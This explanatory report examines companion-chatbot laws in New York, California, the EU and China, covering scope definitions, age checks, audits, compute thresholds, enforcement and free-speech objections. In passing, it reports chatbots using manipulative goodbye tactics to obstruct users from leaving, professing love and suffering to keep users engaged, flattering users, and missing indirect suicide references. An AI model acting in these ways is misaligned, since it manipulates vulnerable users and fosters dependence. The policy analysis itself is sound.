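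State laws matter so much because there is no federal equivalent, but they may not all survive. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous ones. Nelson Mullins notes that an executive order does not override state law as an act of Congress would. The order also asked officials to draft a federal override for Congress, but exempted child-safety laws from it. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, describes states passing laws despite Trump's warnings while Congress does little.

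### Which chatbots count as companions

Most people who turn to AI for company seem to use a general-purpose assistant, so a law that covers only companion apps would miss most of them. For example, it would not cover a 15-year-old who uses an assistant for her homework, then starts telling it every night about her parents' divorce.

New York's Article 47 may not cover general-purpose AI assistants. A chatbot counts as a companion under that law only if it is designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. An assistant that waits for the user to bring up emotions does not meet the second condition. The law also exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and a company could argue that this describes its assistant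 even if thousands of people confide in it.

California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do. It covers a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A bot is exempt as a productivity tool only if it is used for nothing else. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. Excluding them all would be strange, since Adam Raine used ChatGPT.

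Article 48 is the clearest about which products it covers. It applies to any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, and exempts customer-service and research tools only if they cannot respond on other topics. It therefore covers an assistant that helps with essays and also discusses divorce. China's measures exclude question-answering services, work assistants and educational tools that do not provide ongoing emotional interaction. It is less clear whether those measures cover an assistant that offers no characters but that users confide in.

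These definitions matter a great deal to the companies. NPR's investigation *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Google has been pushing for loopholes in the state laws it is helping to write, and that technology companies want wording that exempts some of their key products. A company can have a good reason to want a narrow definition, because rules designed for a virtual girlfriend may make little sense for a maths tutor. But an exemption based on how a product is marketed would still apply when a lonely pupil starts treating the tutor as a friend. New York's later law handles this better because it exempts only tools that cannot talk about anything else.

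### Adults, and how to tell who is one

In New York and California, adults get crisis referrals and notices but hardly any protection against dependence. Under Adam's Law, a company that keeps minors out only has to check ages and publish how it does so. Its chatbot can tell a lonely 50-year-old that it loves him and will suffer if he logs off. Lawmakers generally leave adults to make their own choices, but the goodbye tactics worked on adults in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments.

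These laws need reliable ways to check age because so many of their rules depend on it. From 2027, phones and computers in California must collect a user's age during account setup and send each app a signal showing which of four age brackets the user is in. A company that receives this signal counts as knowing the user's age range. Users don't have to show identification to every app, but a child who borrows a parent's tablet will appear to be an adult. For websites, which may not receive a signal, Eichen and Leong expect companies to follow the state attorney general's proposed regulations. These would allow companies to estimate age from a face or check an official document, for example, but not to rely on a user's own statement of their age.

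New York also bars companies from relying on a user's word that they are an adult. Companies must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information immediately after the check. A law Colorado passed in 2026 requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public, so companies may find it easier to use one system everywhere than to treat each state differently.

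### Testing before release

Neither SB 243 nor Article 47 requires a company to test anything before release. A company must have a protocol for suicidal users, and in California it must publish the details, but it does not have to find out how often the protocol fails. Failures are most likely when users refer to suicide indirectly, and several chatbots missed such references in Clark's tests.

Adam's Law requires a risk assessment in which the company must describe its evaluations and, if it used only public benchmarks, explain why. But the company must assess psychological or emotional harm only when it is "severe" and reasonably foreseeable for a "reasonable child". That standard may not cover a 14-year-old who gradually stops seeing friends, or unusually fragile children, who are most at risk. The law sets no minimum score, and the public will see only a high-level summary of the company's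 protections.

Levy lists independent audits among the law's main requirements, and they should provide a check on companies' own assessments. The first are due by January 2029, but a company with less than $500 million in revenue the year before is exempt until 2032. Character.AI's annualized revenue was about $64 million in August 2026, and Chai's appears to be lower. So the audits will apply to OpenAI, Google and Meta, but the best-known companies that sell only companionship would be exempt for years. China sets its thresholds by number of users, which fits the risk better because a company with little revenue can have millions of users.

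The laws on frontier AI hardly touch companions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and reserves its main duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A common estimate of the computing used in training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training text

GPT-J, the model behind Chai's 2023 experiments, has 6 billion parameters and learned from about 400 billion units of text, or tokens:

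6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²²

That is about 7,000 times below the threshold. Companion companies now use larger models, and when a company adapts an existing model, SB 53 counts the compute used to train the original. A company that adapts a very large open-weight model could therefore exceed the compute threshold, though it would still fall far short of the revenue threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in amended form in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

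Even laboratories that exceed the thresholds do not have to assess emotional dependence under these laws. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot could make a million people lonelier without causing such an incident. SB 53 does not require the emotional-reliance tests that OpenAI runs.

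### Small, foreign and insolvent companies

As written, the American and European laws apply to foreign companies. California's laws cover anyone who makes a companion available to a user in the state, Article 48 lets New York's attorney general act against people outside the state, and the AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based. Italy's fine on Luka, an American company, shows that a regulator can act across borders. Collecting a fine from a small developer with no local office or assets is harder, though app stores could remove the product.

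Latham & Watkins says China's measures probably do not apply to foreign providers. The measures cover only services for the public in China, so they also do not seem to protect people abroad who use Chinese companies' apps. One of these apps, Talkie, from the Shanghai company MiniMax, had the second-highest rate of manipulative replies in De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye test.

A large fine means little to a company that cannot pay it. As an illustration, suppose that Adam's Law had already applied to Character.AI and the company had negligently broken it for every minor in California. It had about 2.1 million American accounts registered to minors, and about 12% of Americans live in California. The maximum penalty would be:

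2,100,000 × 0.12 × $5,000 ≈ $1.3 billion

The winning bid for the whole platform was just over $32 million. New York tries to deal with this problem by making affiliated companies share liability if they structured themselves to avoid it. This would not help if the affiliates had no money either.

The rules on data may also fail to protect children when a company goes bankrupt. From July 2027, Adam's Law will forbid companies to sell personal information that they collected from a child through a companion. It does not define "sell", and California's general privacy law does not treat the transfer of data as part of a bankruptcy as a sale. The ban on sharing children's data for unnecessary purposes might still apply, but a judge would have to decide whether keeping the service running made the transfer necessary.

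### Do the rules work?

Lawmakers rely heavily on reminders that a chatbot is not human. There is little reason to expect much from these reminders, since many of the teenagers attached to chatbots in Namvarpour and colleagues' study already knew this. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and communication, argued in 2026 that reminders could even hurt isolated users by stressing that their listener is not a person. They based this argument on earlier research rather than a trial of reminders.

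The notices are also poorly timed. A notice after three hours of continuous chat would not reach Character.AI's average user, who spent two hours a day on the service. New York's notice at the start of a conversation reaches every user, but people may soon stop reading it.

Rules about what the chatbot says to users have better support. Kim and colleagues showed that changing a chatbot's wording can alter how close children feel to it. De Freitas and colleagues showed that adults leave sooner after a neutral goodbye, so a ban on obstructing exits should shorten some conversations. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that less flattery would leave people slightly more satisfied with their real-life contacts. However, these studies tested chatbot replies rather than laws, and a company may fail to remove a behaviour its model has learned.

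Judging by the trials of Akbulut and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues, switching off memory may protect children's privacy more than it reduces their attachment to AI companions. The two-hour daily cap is harder to judge, because neither the British trial nor the one by OpenAI and MIT assigned people to different amounts of use. The cap would at least affect the heaviest users, whom the trials missed. Researchers could use the new laws to test these effects, for example by comparing Californian teenagers before and after July 2027 with teenagers in states without a cap, if companies share records of how long people chat.

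### Competing proposals

*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to impose a duty of care, which would legally require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would have to show compliance by evaluating their products' safety for minors and publishing the results. The group argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments, and that teenagers may move to the chatbots with the fewest safeguards. It believes such a law would probably have led OpenAI to find and fix the weaknesses in ChatGPT for Teens before release.

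A general duty covers designs that no legislator has thought of, while a list of banned features can go out of date. But under a general duty, a company may not learn what counts as reasonable until a court decides, perhaps years after a child is harmed. An earlier draft of Adam's Law included a duty to ensure that a companion posed no unreasonable risk to minors, and would have let families seek punitive damages. Legislators removed both provisions, along with a yearly public report on the audits.

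Business groups had opposed an earlier version. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an April letter, called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators amended it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded objections to a companion bill with similar provisions. The American Innovators Network thought it would burden startups with disproportionate costs, while the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego thought it did too little for children.

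Others want to keep minors away from companions altogether. The GUARD Act, which a bipartisan group of US senators introduced in October 2025, would ban companies from offering them to anyone under 18. Supporters can argue that a product is hard to make safe when its purpose is attachment. But Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that month because, he said, it might unintentionally cut minors off from chatbots they will need to learn to use. OpenAI similarly praised Adam's Law for combining protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". A company that wants teenage customers has an obvious interest in preserving that access, but a ban would also remove whatever help some teenagers get from companions.

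Free-speech objections are strongest against rules on what a chatbot may express. Article 48 forbids chatbots from giving a 17-year-old anything framed as their personal opinion, which could include an opinion about a novel. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because children have free-speech rights too and the state had not shown that the games harmed them. Companies could make the same argument about companions, since the evidence of harm is also disputed. States would reply that they are regulating how a product is designed, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. The Court was more receptive to age checks in 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring them for pornography sites, but that decision concerned material that minors have no right to see.

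Laws meant to protect children can also limit adults' choices. If a small company in California does not check ages, it must treat every user as a child, so a 70-year-old widow could not have a romantic companion or talk to it for more than two hours a day. If the company does check, she may have to show her face or passport to a business that also stores her most private conversations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed the GUARD Act partly for this reason.

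Protecting children can also require companies to keep more of what children write. Adam's Law requires companies to keep, for at least three years, conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. Those records could help a family prove what happened, as the chat logs did in the Setzer and Raine cases, but they are among the most sensitive records a company could leak.
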